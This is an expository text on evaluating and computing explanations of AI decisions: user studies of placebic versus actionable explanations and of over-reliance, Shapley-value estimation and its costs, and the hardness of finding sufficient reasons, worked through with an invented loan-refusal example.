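A high rating means little without a comparison. One good comparison is a placebic explanation, which has the form of an explanation but adds no information. For example, the bank might say, "Our program assessed your application and found that it did not meet the requirements for approval." The name comes from a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues, who found that people would accept an empty excuse for a small inconvenience.

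In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) compared placebic explanations with what they call actionable ones, which give the reader usable information. The task was to choose the age at which fictional people should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension, to receive the most money over their lives. For a person who should wait until 70, the placebic explanation was that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". The actionable explanation was that this person would live long and should therefore file later to get higher monthly payments.

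The researchers divided 189 people into three groups of 63. Everyone practised on ten scenarios and saw the best ages after each answer. One group received nothing more, one also received placebic explanations, and one also received actionable explanations. Everyone then took a test of ten new scenarios without help and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

| Explanations during practice | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in the test (years) |
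|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Actionable | 2.95 | 2.52 |

The actionable group made significantly smaller errors in the test than the placebic group. It also made smaller errors than the group without explanations, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07); its bonuses were significantly larger. The placebic group did no better than the group without explanations.

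Yet people were about equally satisfied with the placebic and actionable helpers. A statistical test showed that the average satisfaction ratings were within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale. Ratings of how much the explanations had helped were somewhat higher for the actionable ones, but the study could establish neither a difference nor equivalence. Only one of the three ratings therefore supports the finding that empty explanations satisfy people as well as actionable ones.

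Participants who made smaller errors were also happier with the practice section (correlation −0.39) and thought the explanations had helped more (−0.32), whichever kind they had read. These correlations account for only 10% to 15% of the variation in errors, so a developer can't substitute ratings for a test. The study is limited because nearly all its participants were beginners, and the researchers wrote the explanations by hand to describe a pension calculator rather than a machine-learning model.

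### Why people overrate completeness and their own understanding

Experiments on everyday explanations suggest why people can be satisfied with an insufficient explanation. *How people detect incomplete explanations* (Korman and Khemlani, 2018) proposes that a reader pictures the events an explanation describes. The explanation seems complete if all the events fit into one picture and incomplete if the reader needs several.

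"Being outside made you breathe in pollen, and the pollen made you sneeze" is a causal chain, while "Being outside made you sneeze, and having a cold made you sneeze" gives two causes that the reader has to picture separately. Korman and Khemlani asked 50 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how complete they found explanations about imaginary devices, creatures and other things. Chains averaged 3.26, two causes of one effect 2.83, and one cause with two effects 2.64. In an earlier experiment, an explanation with one link scored 2.71 and a chain with two links scored 3.56. *New theory on explanatory completeness* summarises later experiments in which an unexplained gap between the events also made explanations seem less complete.

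The bank's letter gives two separate causes for one refusal. A chain such as "You have no steady income, which lowered your score, which led to the refusal" leaves out the account history, but on this theory it could seem more complete than the letter. Nobody has tested this on loan refusals, but the theory suggests that readers notice a missing link between facts they have been given and cannot tell from a tidy chain that a separate cause has been left out.

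People can misjudge their own understanding because they can follow an explanation of one output without ever trying to apply it to another. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment in which Chromik and colleagues gave people explanations of single outputs that were not enough to understand the system. The participants, especially those without expertise, thought they understood it, but rated their understanding lower after a test of their mental models. A developer can measure this change by asking users to rate their understanding before and after a test.

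Explanations do not always have this effect. In two experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, some experts received an explanation of an AI system's overall logic before a series of predictions. They became better at judging their own ability to do the task, so they handed cases to the AI more often and more effectively. But a high score on knowing when to hand over a case doesn't establish that someone knows how the AI works, or the reverse.

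### Predicting the model's outputs

A developer can measure understanding directly with a simulation test, in which she shows users new cases and asks what the model will do with each. She randomly assigns users to read the explanation, a placebo explanation or nothing, and gives every group the same cases. She also has to remove any wording that reveals the answer, because users can easily predict the decision from a letter that begins "We have refused your loan application".

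The choice of cases matters as much as the number of people. The bank's program refuses 11 of the 16 possible combinations of inputs, so anyone who always answers "refuse" gets 69% right. Someone who wrongly believes that only a steady income matters also gets 11 right, although she has learned something. If the test uses only the eight combinations with no past default, she gets seven right and the person who always answers "refuse" gets three. The bank should report what score simple guessing would get, and include enough approvals to tell the groups apart.

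Users who score well on simulation tests may still make poor decisions. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, cite a finding by Buçinca and colleagues that these tests are poor predictors of success in real tasks. Liao and colleagues say this is because the tests don't capture what users need explained or how users process explanations when they have other work to do. In the apartment-price experiments, too, the people best at guessing the model's predictions did not make better use of them. Liao and colleagues suggest testing whether users who must decide when to rely on an AI system can tell which of its outputs are uncertain.

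### Predicting what happens when the inputs change

A harder version starts from a case the user has read about and changes part of it. This is the right test for the refused applicant, who wants to know what would get her a loan. The bank can describe four versions of her file, with and without a steady income and with and without a long account history, keeping her other facts the same. The program refuses only the version that lacks both.

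| What the reader believes | Correct predictions out of 4 |
|---|---|
| Either a steady income or a long account history is enough | 4 |
| Only a steady income would help | 3 |
| Both are necessary | 2 |
| Nothing would help | 1 |

All these readers correctly predict the original refusal, so asking only about that output would not distinguish them. Their predictions for the changed versions also show what they misunderstood. A reader who expects a refusal despite a long account history has probably not learned that account history counts, and one who expects a refusal when only one of the improvements is made has missed the word "either".

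The test measures only what people learned about the changes it includes. All four versions describe someone who has never defaulted, so a reader could get full marks without knowing that a past default rules out approval. That is acceptable for this applicant, but the auditor's test has to include past defaults. With only four questions, a person who guesses by tossing a coin gets them all right one time in 16. The bank can ask for reasons or add more invented applicants.

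### Decisions, including the rejection of wrong advice

When users have to act on the model's output, the most direct evidence is how well they act. They can err through over-reliance, accepting the AI's advice when it is wrong, or under-reliance, rejecting it when it is right. A decision study can measure both only if it includes cases where the model is wrong and the tester knows the correct answer.

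The loan officer's pass condition used 20 refusals, five of which resulted from a wrong input. These invented officers show why the tester should report the two kinds of mistake separately:

| Officer | Wrong refusals caught | Correct refusals overruled | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every refusal | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 | 15 of 20 |
| Overrules whatever looks odd | 4 of 5 | 4 of 15 | 15 of 20 |
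| Meets the bank's condition | 4 of 5 | 0 of 15 | 19 of 20 |

The officer who never checks anything has the same total as the one who catches most of the errors. If the program were right more often than its users, blind acceptance would look like an improvement over people working alone. A study therefore needs a group without AI, a group that sees only the AI's output, and a group that also sees the explanation. Only comparing the last two groups shows what the explanation adds.

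An explanation can seem more or less helpful when users' accuracy is measured separately for each kind of case. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people judged whether a text was written by a human or an AI. Five kinds of explanation raised accuracy on human-written texts to between 60% and 63%, but none raised it above 50% on AI-generated texts. Explanations from a model trained on people's decisions did better, with an overall accuracy of 63.8%.

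The same experiment shows that testing on simulated users can mislead. Given the explanations from before this training, a language model standing in for the participants made the right decision 76.4% of the time, while real people were close to chance. The researchers suspect that the language model could already recognise AI-generated text and so needed the explanations less. A developer can still use simulated readers to find obvious mistakes in the test materials.

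Persuasiveness is another poor guide. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that 24 of the 80 people who saw only an AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI. The proportion was similar with neutral explanations and lower with explanations designed to persuade. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weak evidence, but their other results also showed no benefit from persuasion.

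### An audit of eight Shapley explanations

The most detailed recent decision study, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), tested eight versions of the Shapley value in fraud detection. The versions differ in what they substitute for an absent input. To keep everything else equal, the researchers computed all eight by the same method and displayed them on the same screen.

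Thirty-seven people, including five professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five datasets covering maternal health, income, two kinds of credit, and real card payments. Reviewers saw the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four inputs with the largest Shapley values, and short written reasons. Some reviews had no explanation, as a baseline. Reviewers then decided whether each case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate, or strong, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing.

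The results in the table are odds ratios, which compare the odds of a correct, clear or more confident response. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The baseline for accuracy, confidence and time is a review without an explanation, and for clarity it is the average explanation.

| What replaces an absent input | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 | 1.16 |
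| The average value | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 | 1.03 |
| Any value in a range, equally likely | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 | 1.11 |
| Values taken together from real records | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.01 |
| Values taken separately from real records | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 | 1.06 |
| Values from records similar to the case | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 | 1.05 |
| Values that would change the output | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
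| Values from records with chosen outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 1.04 |

No version reliably improved accuracy, and none made the typical review faster. Reviewers were more confident with every version, clearly so with four. Regardless of version, they did much worse on cases where the model's score was further from the truth. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically. Higher confidence without a reliable gain in accuracy is consistent with that bias, but it doesn't directly measure how often people accepted wrong advice.

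The study also doesn't rule out a useful improvement. Given the standard error, the true odds ratio for the version with the best accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.7. The many reviews came from only 37 people, most of whom knew little about the subjects they were judging.

The researchers then checked whether automatic scores, including deletion tests, could predict what people thought, but none of the standard scores was associated with greater clarity or confidence. The version based on records with chosen outputs concentrated its values on the fewest inputs and did best when the researchers restored inputs in order of importance, yet people found it confusing. Concentrating the values did not make the explanation shorter to read, because the screen always showed four inputs. Good scores on deletion tests therefore cannot replace a test with users.

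### Whether explanations improve decisions on average

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles on classification tasks, and its findings agree with the audit's. People with AI advice and explanations did better than people working alone (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people who had the AI's advice without an explanation (7,706 participants). Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so even that small gain may be an overestimate. The type of explanation (feature attributions, counterfactuals or similar examples) made no significant difference.

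Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, set a higher standard by testing whether a person with an AI does better than either would alone. They re-analysed 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues collected in 2024, and measured the difference in standard deviations. When people had explanations but never learned the correct answers, the pair did 0.31 worse than its better member (95% interval 0.11 to 0.48 worse). When people had explanations and also saw the correct answer after each case, the pair did 0.30 better, but the interval ran from 0.18 worse to 0.48 better.

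Such feedback could teach people which explanations to believe. But only ten of the 74 studies provided it, and none compared groups with and without it, so other differences between the studies may explain the result. The bank could test this on its own officers by telling a random half of them, after each practice file, whether the refusal was right.

Averages also hide wide variation between studies. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* includes 13 studies of performance with explanations. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, people without medical training read radiology reports. Their majority decisions matched the experts' more often when they had explanations.

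Sometimes an explanation fails because it contains nothing useful for the decision. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) calculates how well an ideal user could do with the available information, then compares this with how well people did. All three kinds of explanation improved people's decisions about whether hotel reviews were deceptive. When people judged whether a text was favourable, the explanations added little to what they could already tell and, unsurprisingly, helped little. Developers can use this calculation to decide whether to improve an explanation's content or its presentation.

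### When people check an explanation

Even a useful explanation can't prevent errors if nobody uses it to check the AI's advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. They can accept the advice, do the task themselves or use the explanation to check the advice. If checking takes as much effort as doing the task, an explanation gives them no new reason to check.

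They think many earlier experiments found no benefit because the explanations tested saved people no effort. For example, to check an explanation of an answer to a reading-comprehension question, a person must read much the same passage as she would to answer the question herself.

Five studies tested this with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance in harder mazes, where working alone took more effort, but not in easy ones. In the harder mazes, the reduction was larger when the explanations were easier to understand. People also accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when a correct answer earned more money. In the last study, people valued explanations more when they were easier to understand or came with harder tasks.

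Explanations work well for mazes because anyone can check whether a route reaches the exit. A loan officer can't check a refusal this way from a list of Shapley values. His note is more useful for checking because it directs him to two entries in the file.

A simple version of the trade-off is that he should check if:

time to check < chance of an error × chance that checking finds it × time the error would cost

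Suppose 5% of refusals are wrong, checking finds 80% of the errors, and each undetected error later takes up an hour of the user's time. Checking a refusal therefore saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes of later work, so the user has good reason to read a one-minute note but skip a five-minute report.

The same sum shows how a decision study can mislead. With five wrong refusals in 20 files, checking is worth up to 0.25 × 0.8 × 60 = 12 minutes, so officers may check far more carefully in the test than at work. The bank can use the 20 files to test whether officers are able to spot the errors, then hide a few known errors among many ordinary files to see how often officers catch them in normal work.

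Designers can also force people to think, for instance by delaying the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which such measures reduced over-reliance but made people accept correct advice less often. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which is another reason not to choose an explanation by how users rate it.

### Gain per minute of reading

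Researchers usually report accuracy and time separately, as the survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) does. To compare explanations of different lengths, a developer can combine them:

gain per minute = (correct answers with the explanation − correct answers without it) ÷ minutes spent reading

The answers can be predictions or decisions. The subtraction has the same purpose as in the goodness formula. If an explanation also changes how long users spend on the task itself, the developer should divide by the total extra time instead. Extra material is not always worth the time it takes. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* reports studies in which explanations, particularly several types at once, increased mental effort or slowed people down. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*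 (2025) mentions a study in which people given a lot of information did not perform significantly differently from people given little.

In this invented example, the bank randomly divides 90 people into three groups of 30. One group reads nothing, one reads a short explanation, and one reads a long explanation. Each person then predicts the program's decision on each of ten changed applications.

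| Group | Average correct out of 10 | Gain | Reading time | Gain per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 5.5 | – | – | – |
| Short explanation | 7.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 minutes | 3.0 |
| Long explanation | 7.6 | 2.1 | 3 minutes | 0.7 |

If individual scores in every group have a standard deviation of 1.8, the standard error of a difference between two groups of 30 is √(1.8²/30 + 1.8²/30), or about 0.46, and a 95% interval is the difference plus or minus about 0.9. The interval for the gain in correct answers is 0.6 to 2.4 with the short explanation and 1.2 to 3.0 with the long one, so both probably help. If we treat the reading times as exact, the short explanation yields 1.2 to 4.8 extra correct answers per minute and the long one 0.4 to 1.0, so the short one is more efficient even allowing for chance.

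Whether the long explanation teaches people more is much less certain. Its advantage over the short one is 0.6, with an interval from −0.3 to 1.5. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.6, the bank would need about 140 people in each group. It can't avoid this by counting the 300 answers in each group as 300 separate observations, because answers from the same person tend to be similar. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used a statistical model that accounts for this.

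The bank should not choose an explanation by gain per minute alone, because that measure favours very short texts. A sentence that takes five seconds to read and adds only 0.3 correct answers would score 3.6 per minute, more than either explanation here, while teaching people almost nothing. The bank should first discard explanations that fail the pass condition, then compare the rest by how many correct answers each additional minute adds. Going from the short explanation to the long one takes 2.5 more minutes and adds 0.6 correct answers, or 0.24 per minute.

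Whether the longer explanation is worth the extra reading time depends on how often the reader will use what she learns. If a trainee reads it once and then predicts 100 applications with the same advantage, she gets about six more right for an extra 2.5 minutes of reading. A loan officer who needs a new explanation for each of 40 files a day would spend an extra 100 minutes reading and, at the same rate, get two or three more decisions right.

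## Setting a computing budget for explaining single outputs

A loan officer who reads 40 explanations a day needs time to read them, and the bank needs computing time to produce them. This computing time is negligible for a program with four inputs, but one explanation for a neural network can take seconds or minutes. Extra computing time makes Shapley values more accurate, and it makes sufficient reasons shorter or their guarantees firmer.

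### Shapley values for the refused loan

To calculate Shapley values, the bank first has to define v(S), the model's output when only the inputs in a set S are known. For the refusal, v(S) can be the probability that the model refuses when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others are equally likely to be 0 or 1. This probability is 68.75% with no inputs known and 100% with all four known. The Shapley values divide the rise of 31.25 percentage points among the inputs.

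For input i out of d inputs, Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026), in *OperatorSHAP*, give the formula as:

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which those in S come first and i comes next. The second bracket is the change in v when i joins S. With four inputs, the weight is 1/4 when S is empty or has three inputs, and 1/12 otherwise.

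This is the whole calculation for the applicant's lack of a steady income:

| Facts already known | Probability of refusal before | Probability after adding income | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.75% | 87.5% | +0.1875 | 1/4 |
| No past default | 37.5% | 75% | +0.375 | 1/12 |
| Short account history | 75% | 100% | +0.25 | 1/12 |
| Low debt | 62.5% | 75% | +0.125 | 1/12 |
| No past default, short history | 50% | 100% | +0.5 | 1/12 |
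| No past default, low debt | 25% | 50% | +0.25 | 1/12 |
| Short history, low debt | 75% | 100% | +0.25 | 1/12 |
| All three | 50% | 100% | +0.5 | 1/4 |

Multiplying each change by its weight and adding the results gives +0.318. The same calculation gives +0.234 for her short account history, −0.182 for her clean default record and −0.057 for her low debt. Before rounding, the four numbers add up to exactly 0.3125.

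The formula is popular because it is the only one with all four of these properties: the values add up to the total, two inputs that always have the same effect get the same value, an input that never has any effect gets zero, and the values for the sum of two models are the sums of the values for each model.

These properties don't make the numbers useful for every task. The applicant can't tell from +0.318 and +0.234 that either improvement would be enough by itself, so the bank's letter is more useful for planning a new application, and it takes less computing to produce. The values suit someone who wants to compare how strongly each fact counted, although no version of them reliably improved reviewers' accuracy in the fraud-detection audit by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues.

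The calculation needs v for all 16 sets of inputs. A program with 30 inputs has 2<sup>30</sup> sets, which is more than a billion. At a thousandth of a second per set, one explanation would take over 12 days. A real model usually takes longer, because it has to run many times for each set to average over the values of the unknown inputs.

### Estimating the values by sampling

A sampling program avoids evaluating most of the sets by drawing random orders of the inputs. For each order, it starts with no inputs known, reveals them one at a time, and records how much each one changes v. An input's average change over many orders estimates its Shapley value. *Selective Explanations* (2024) gives the number of model runs for m orders of d inputs as md + 1, if each set takes one run. A hundred orders of 30 inputs would take 3,001 runs.

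The estimate becomes more accurate only slowly as the number of sampled orders grows. In the loan example, the change due to income varies between 0.125 and 0.5 depending on the order, with a standard deviation of 0.14. The standard error of the average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of orders, so it is 0.028 with 25 orders and 0.014 with 100. Halving the error takes four times as many orders, and dividing it by ten takes a hundred times as many.

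*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured this with an explanation method for signals such as heartbeats. On one artificial signal, the error fell almost exactly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of orders. After 128 orders, the error was still about 14% of an average contribution, and halving it to 7% would take 512 orders.

Results also vary with the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. The four loan inputs have 24 possible orders, and in nine of them the account history changes the probability of refusal more than the income does. A bank that sampled only one order would name the wrong fact as the main reason 37.5% of the time. Yang (2026) found in *Beyond Surface Alignment* that estimates for language models also differ from seed to seed, and that the ranking of words is less stable for longer texts.

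Repeated runs can give very different explanations even with hundreds of samples. In *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic*, Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues (2025) explained image classifications with KernelSHAP, a common sampling method that draws random sets of inputs and fits the contributions to the outputs. They divided each picture into 49 patches and ran the model on 500 altered copies. When they repeated this with new random copies, the ten most important patches in the two runs had an average overlap of 0.211 (the number of shared patches divided by the number in either list). That corresponds to three or four shared patches out of ten, compared with about two if the patches were picked at random.

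A bank could fix the random seed so that the same application always gets the same explanation. This makes the explanation repeatable but no more accurate, and it hides how much the explanation varies between seeds.

### When to stop sampling

Researchers often choose a fixed number of samples, as Yoshikawa and colleagues did, or continue until the numbers themselves have settled. But an applicant who reads two reasons in a letter never sees the numbers. For her, the bank can stop when further sampling would not change the reasons in the letter. A simple version of this rule has four steps:

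1. Decide how many reasons to show and whether to rank them.
2. Draw 30 orders. For each order, subtract the contribution of every input left out of the explanation from that of every input included in it. If the explanation ranks its reasons, also subtract each reason's contribution from that of the one above it.
3. Average each difference over the orders and calculate its standard error. Stop if every average is at least three standard errors above zero.
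4. Otherwise draw 30 more orders and test again, up to a limit chosen in advance.

The figures of 30 and three are conventional. Two standard errors would be too lenient, because repeated testing raises the chance of a false lead.

For the applicant's letter, which lists two disadvantages without ranking them, the first 30 orders are enough. Each disadvantage leads every favourable fact by at least 0.292, or about seven standard errors. Ranking the two disadvantages is harder, because income leads account history by only 0.083 and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.26 between orders. The bank would need about 90 orders, three times as many, to establish that lead, and the applicant couldn't use the ranking because improving either one is enough.

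If two inputs contribute exactly the same amount, sampling will never separate them, so the rule needs a limit. When the bank reaches the limit, it can show both inputs and state that they counted about equally.

The heartbeat study offers some support for stopping early. After 128 orders, when the contributions were still 14% off, the ranking of the signal's regions had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from the longest run. That result comes from one artificial signal, and the photographs show that rankings can take far longer to settle. The bank should therefore test the differences for each output rather than copy a sample size from another study.

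The rule controls only the error due to sampling. If the bank's assumption that unknown inputs are equally likely to be 0 or 1 is poor, more samples will make the estimate more precise but won't correct the error caused by that assumption.

### Exact shortcuts, grouped inputs and gradients

The structure of some models makes sampling unnecessary. The bank's score is a weighted sum. When the inputs to such a sum are independent, each input's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. The averages are all ½, so the applicant's clean default record contributes 3 × (1 − ½) = +1.5 points. Her income contributes −1, her account history −0.5 and her low debt +0.5. These contributions add up to +0.5, the difference between her score of 4 and the average score of 3.5.

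Four multiplications have replaced the sum over 16 sets, but they explain the score rather than the refusal. For an engineer checking the weights, explaining the score is more useful. Stiller and colleagues cite methods that exploit the structure of decision trees and nearest-neighbour models, so a developer should look for a similar shortcut before resorting to sampling.

Another way to save computing is to treat several inputs as one. Thirty inputs divided into five groups give only 32 possible sets of groups. *SalaMAnder* (Xin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) did this for language models given worked mathematics examples, by scoring whole mathematical expressions instead of single tokens. It also limited the number of samples for each set size and stored every result for reuse. With n expressions and at most m samples per size, this reduces the number of evaluations from about 2<sup>n+1</sup>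 to at most 2mn<sup>2</sup>. For 20 expressions and ten samples per size, that is at most 8,000 evaluations instead of about two million.

Groups can also be easier to read. Menadjiev and colleagues divided each heartbeat into the named waves that cardiologists use, because a doctor can do little with the fact that sample 137 was important. But a group hides the separate effects of its features. If the bank combined income and account history into "financial stability", the group would have a Shapley value of 0.521, and the applicant would not learn that improving one of them was enough. Besides changing the amount of computation, grouping slightly changes what is measured, since the two separate values add up to 0.552.

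Grouping doesn't keep computing time down if the developer then adds more data. When Menadjiev and colleagues explained three channels of a heart recording instead of one, the time per explanation rose from 2.4 to 94.4 seconds. Their measure of faithfulness, the correlation between a region's importance and the effect of replacing it, rose from 0.659 to 0.735. Whether that gain justifies 39 times the computing time depends on whether the doctor needs the other channels.

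Gradient methods need little computing because they use the model's sensitivity to small changes. Integrated gradients, for example, moves all the inputs together in small steps from a baseline to their actual values and adds up the sensitivity to each input along the way. In the speed test in *FastSHAP* (2021), three gradient methods each took a minute or less to explain 1,000 small photographs, while KernelSHAP took more than seven and a half hours.

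Integrated gradients can come very close to Shapley values when the output changes smoothly. Stiller and colleagues compared the method with Shapley values estimated by long sampling runs, using models that simulate physical processes. At 64 grid points, the correlation was 0.999 for one fluid equation but only 0.73 for shallow water. When they turned the output into a yes-or-no decision, integrated gradients gave every input a contribution of zero, because a tiny change almost never pushes a decision across its threshold. The same would happen with the bank's refusal, so the bank could apply the method only to the score.

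### Explainers trained to produce values in one pass

A company that has to explain thousands of outputs from the same model can train a second network to predict the contributions directly. *FastSHAP* introduced a widely used way to do this. At each training step, the program picks an input and a random set S, adds up the network's predicted contributions for the members of S, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between that sum and v(S). After training, the network produces all the contributions in a single pass, and a final correction makes them add up to the right total.

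The other approach is to calculate ordinary sampled Shapley values for many inputs and train the network to reproduce them. Preparing these examples takes most of the computing. According to *Stochastic Amortization* (2024), 50 rounds of training on an image task took as much computing as 183 extra samples per image, while KernelSHAP typically needed more than 512 samples per image to produce the examples.

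Menadjiev and colleagues report that a trained explainer cut the time needed to explain one heartbeat about a thousandfold, from 17.9 seconds. Their detailed timings differ somewhat, with a median of 12.55 seconds for the full method and 0.035 seconds for the trained explainer they recommend, which is about 360 times faster. A simpler version took 0.006 seconds.

The faster explanations were less faithful. The recommended explainer's faithfulness score on heartbeats fell from 0.828 to 0.776, still above the 0.646 of the best competing method in that comparison. On artificial signals with less structure to learn from, it fell from 0.872 to 0.556. A developer can't assume the loss will be as small on her data as it was on heartbeats.

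Other studies also found that a trained explainer does better than a short sampling run and worse than a very long one. In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022), KernelSHAP needed about 120,000 model runs to match the accuracy of one pass through the trained explainer. Drawing samples in pairs reduced this to about 40,000. But KernelSHAP did better than the trained explainer on deletion tests when it ran until its values converged. Yang's trained explainer for text was more faithful than KernelSHAP with 200 samples, but less so than methods that used more computation.

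Training may remove some of the noise in the examples. Yoshikawa and colleagues trained an image model to produce its own explanations, then transferred that ability to other models by adding the resulting change in weights. The top ten patches from these models overlapped with the original sampled explanations by 0.279, compared with 0.211 for a second sampling run. This method changes the models that make the predictions, and their average accuracy fell from 89.0% to 88.6%. A company that is not allowed to change its model at all needs a separate explainer or ordinary sampling.

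### Working out when training pays for itself

A trained explainer has a large cost at the start and a tiny one for each explanation. It breaks even after this many explanations:

break-even = training time ÷ (time per explanation by the old method − time per explanation by the new one)

In the study by Yoshikawa and colleagues, setting up the new method took 100.4 hours on one graphics processor, or 361,440 seconds. KernelSHAP took 0.257 seconds per image and the new method 0.00039 seconds, so each explanation saved about 0.2566 seconds. At that rate, it takes about 1.41 million explanations to recover the setup time. The number is so high because 91.4 of the 100.4 hours went on running KernelSHAP on 1.28 million training images, which the company has to do before it can use the new method.

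Break-even points vary widely between studies, partly because the studies compare the new method with different alternatives. The two rows for *FastSHAP* come from its running times.

| Trained explainer | Alternative | Explanations needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| *FastSHAP*, small photographs | KernelSHAP | About 1,500 |
| *FastSHAP*, small photographs | Integrated gradients | About 800,000 |
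| Stiller and colleagues, physical simulations | Several sampling methods | 11,000 to 370,000 |
| Yoshikawa and colleagues, photographs | KernelSHAP with 500 samples | 1.41 million |

In *Learn to Rank* (2026), the explainer for images broke even after between about 530 and 52,000 explanations, depending on the alternative it was compared with, the length of training and whether the program refined each explanation afterwards. Halving the number of altered images per training step cut the training time on four graphics processors from about 4.5 hours to two, with a small loss of quality.

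Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a neural network that has 30 inputs, and that explaining a refusal takes 2 seconds by sampling or 0.01 seconds with a trained explainer. Training the explainer would take 50 hours, or 180,000 seconds. It would save 1.99 seconds per refusal, so the bank would need 180,000 ÷ 1.99, or about 90,000 refusals, to make up the training time. At 400 refusals a day, that would take seven and a half months. If the bank updates its network every six months and has to retrain the explainer each time, training will take more time than the explainer saves.

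Stiller and colleagues acknowledge that their method has this problem, because few people outside industry need so many explanations before they change the model. The bank should also improve the old method before it calculates the break-even point. If the stopping rule cut sampling from 2 seconds to half a second, the trained explainer would need about 367,000 refusals, or two and a half years, to break even.

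The time allowed for each explanation matters as well as the total computing time. A payment system may have to produce an explanation within milliseconds, while the customer waits, and sampling can't meet that limit even if the company needs few explanations. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues therefore used trained explainers, which they found mostly picked out the same top inputs as long sampling runs. An explanation that a refused applicant receives in a letter the next day can take longer to compute.

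### Why smallest sufficient reasons are hard to find

Developers usually want the smallest sufficient reason, because it gives users less to read. Finding it can take far longer than estimating Shapley values, and theorists have studied how the difficulty grows with the number of inputs. They call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows like a fixed power of the input's size rather than, for example, doubling with each extra input.

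Bassan, Huang and Katz review the main results. Finding the smallest sufficient reason for a decision tree's output is NP-hard. A polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Most researchers believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved this.

For a decision tree, finding the smallest set is hard only because there are so many sets to check. A program can quickly check any one set by following every branch compatible with the fixed inputs and seeing whether they all end in the same decision. A neural network has no short list of branches, so checking even one set means ruling out every combination of the other inputs that might change the output. The search then has two layers, because a program must look for a small set and also establish that the output stays the same for all values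 of the other inputs. Problems of this form belong to a class that theorists believe is harder than NP, and finding a network's smallest sufficient reason is among the hardest of them.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) proved in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* that, in the worst case, even guaranteeing a set close to the smallest size is intractable for neural networks. If the program replaces the other inputs with fixed or random values, it is NP-hard to guarantee a set within a factor of n<sup>1−ε</sup> of the smallest, where n is the number of inputs and ε is any small positive number. A factor of n would guarantee nothing, because the full input is at most n times as large as any nonempty set.

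Other kinds of reason are easier to compute. For a decision tree, a program can find the smallest counterfactual, which tells the applicant what to change, in polynomial time. It can also quickly find a sufficient reason with no superfluous facts, though not necessarily the smallest one. This doesn't hold for the probabilistic version, because adding a true fact to a reason can lower the probability of the output.

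Finding reasons for the whole rule is computationally easier than finding them for a single output. Bassan, Huang and Katz proved that a program that averages over a fixed collection of records can find, in polynomial time, a set of reasons with nothing superfluous. This holds for any model that runs in polynomial time, including a neural network.

These hardness results assume only that P and NP are different, meaning that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved in polynomial time. Whether P and NP are different is still unknown.

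### Working within the worst-case limits

A hardness theorem rules out a method that is fast on every model and every input, so the developer can't promise in advance that the search will always find the smallest set in a reasonable time. The theorem does not predict how long a search will take on one bank's model. Bassan, Eliav and Gur note that their theorems do not directly determine the running times of practical search methods.

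She can often do without that promise. If the applicant's letter has room for at most three reasons, the program has to check only sets of up to three inputs. Thirty inputs have 30 + 435 + 4,060 = 4,525 such sets, compared with more than a billion sets of all sizes. If none of the smaller sets is sufficient, the bank knows that no sufficient explanation will fit in the letter, and it can lower the required probability or choose another kind of explanation. For a neural network, the bank would have to estimate the probability for each set by sampling, because an exact check could take too long.

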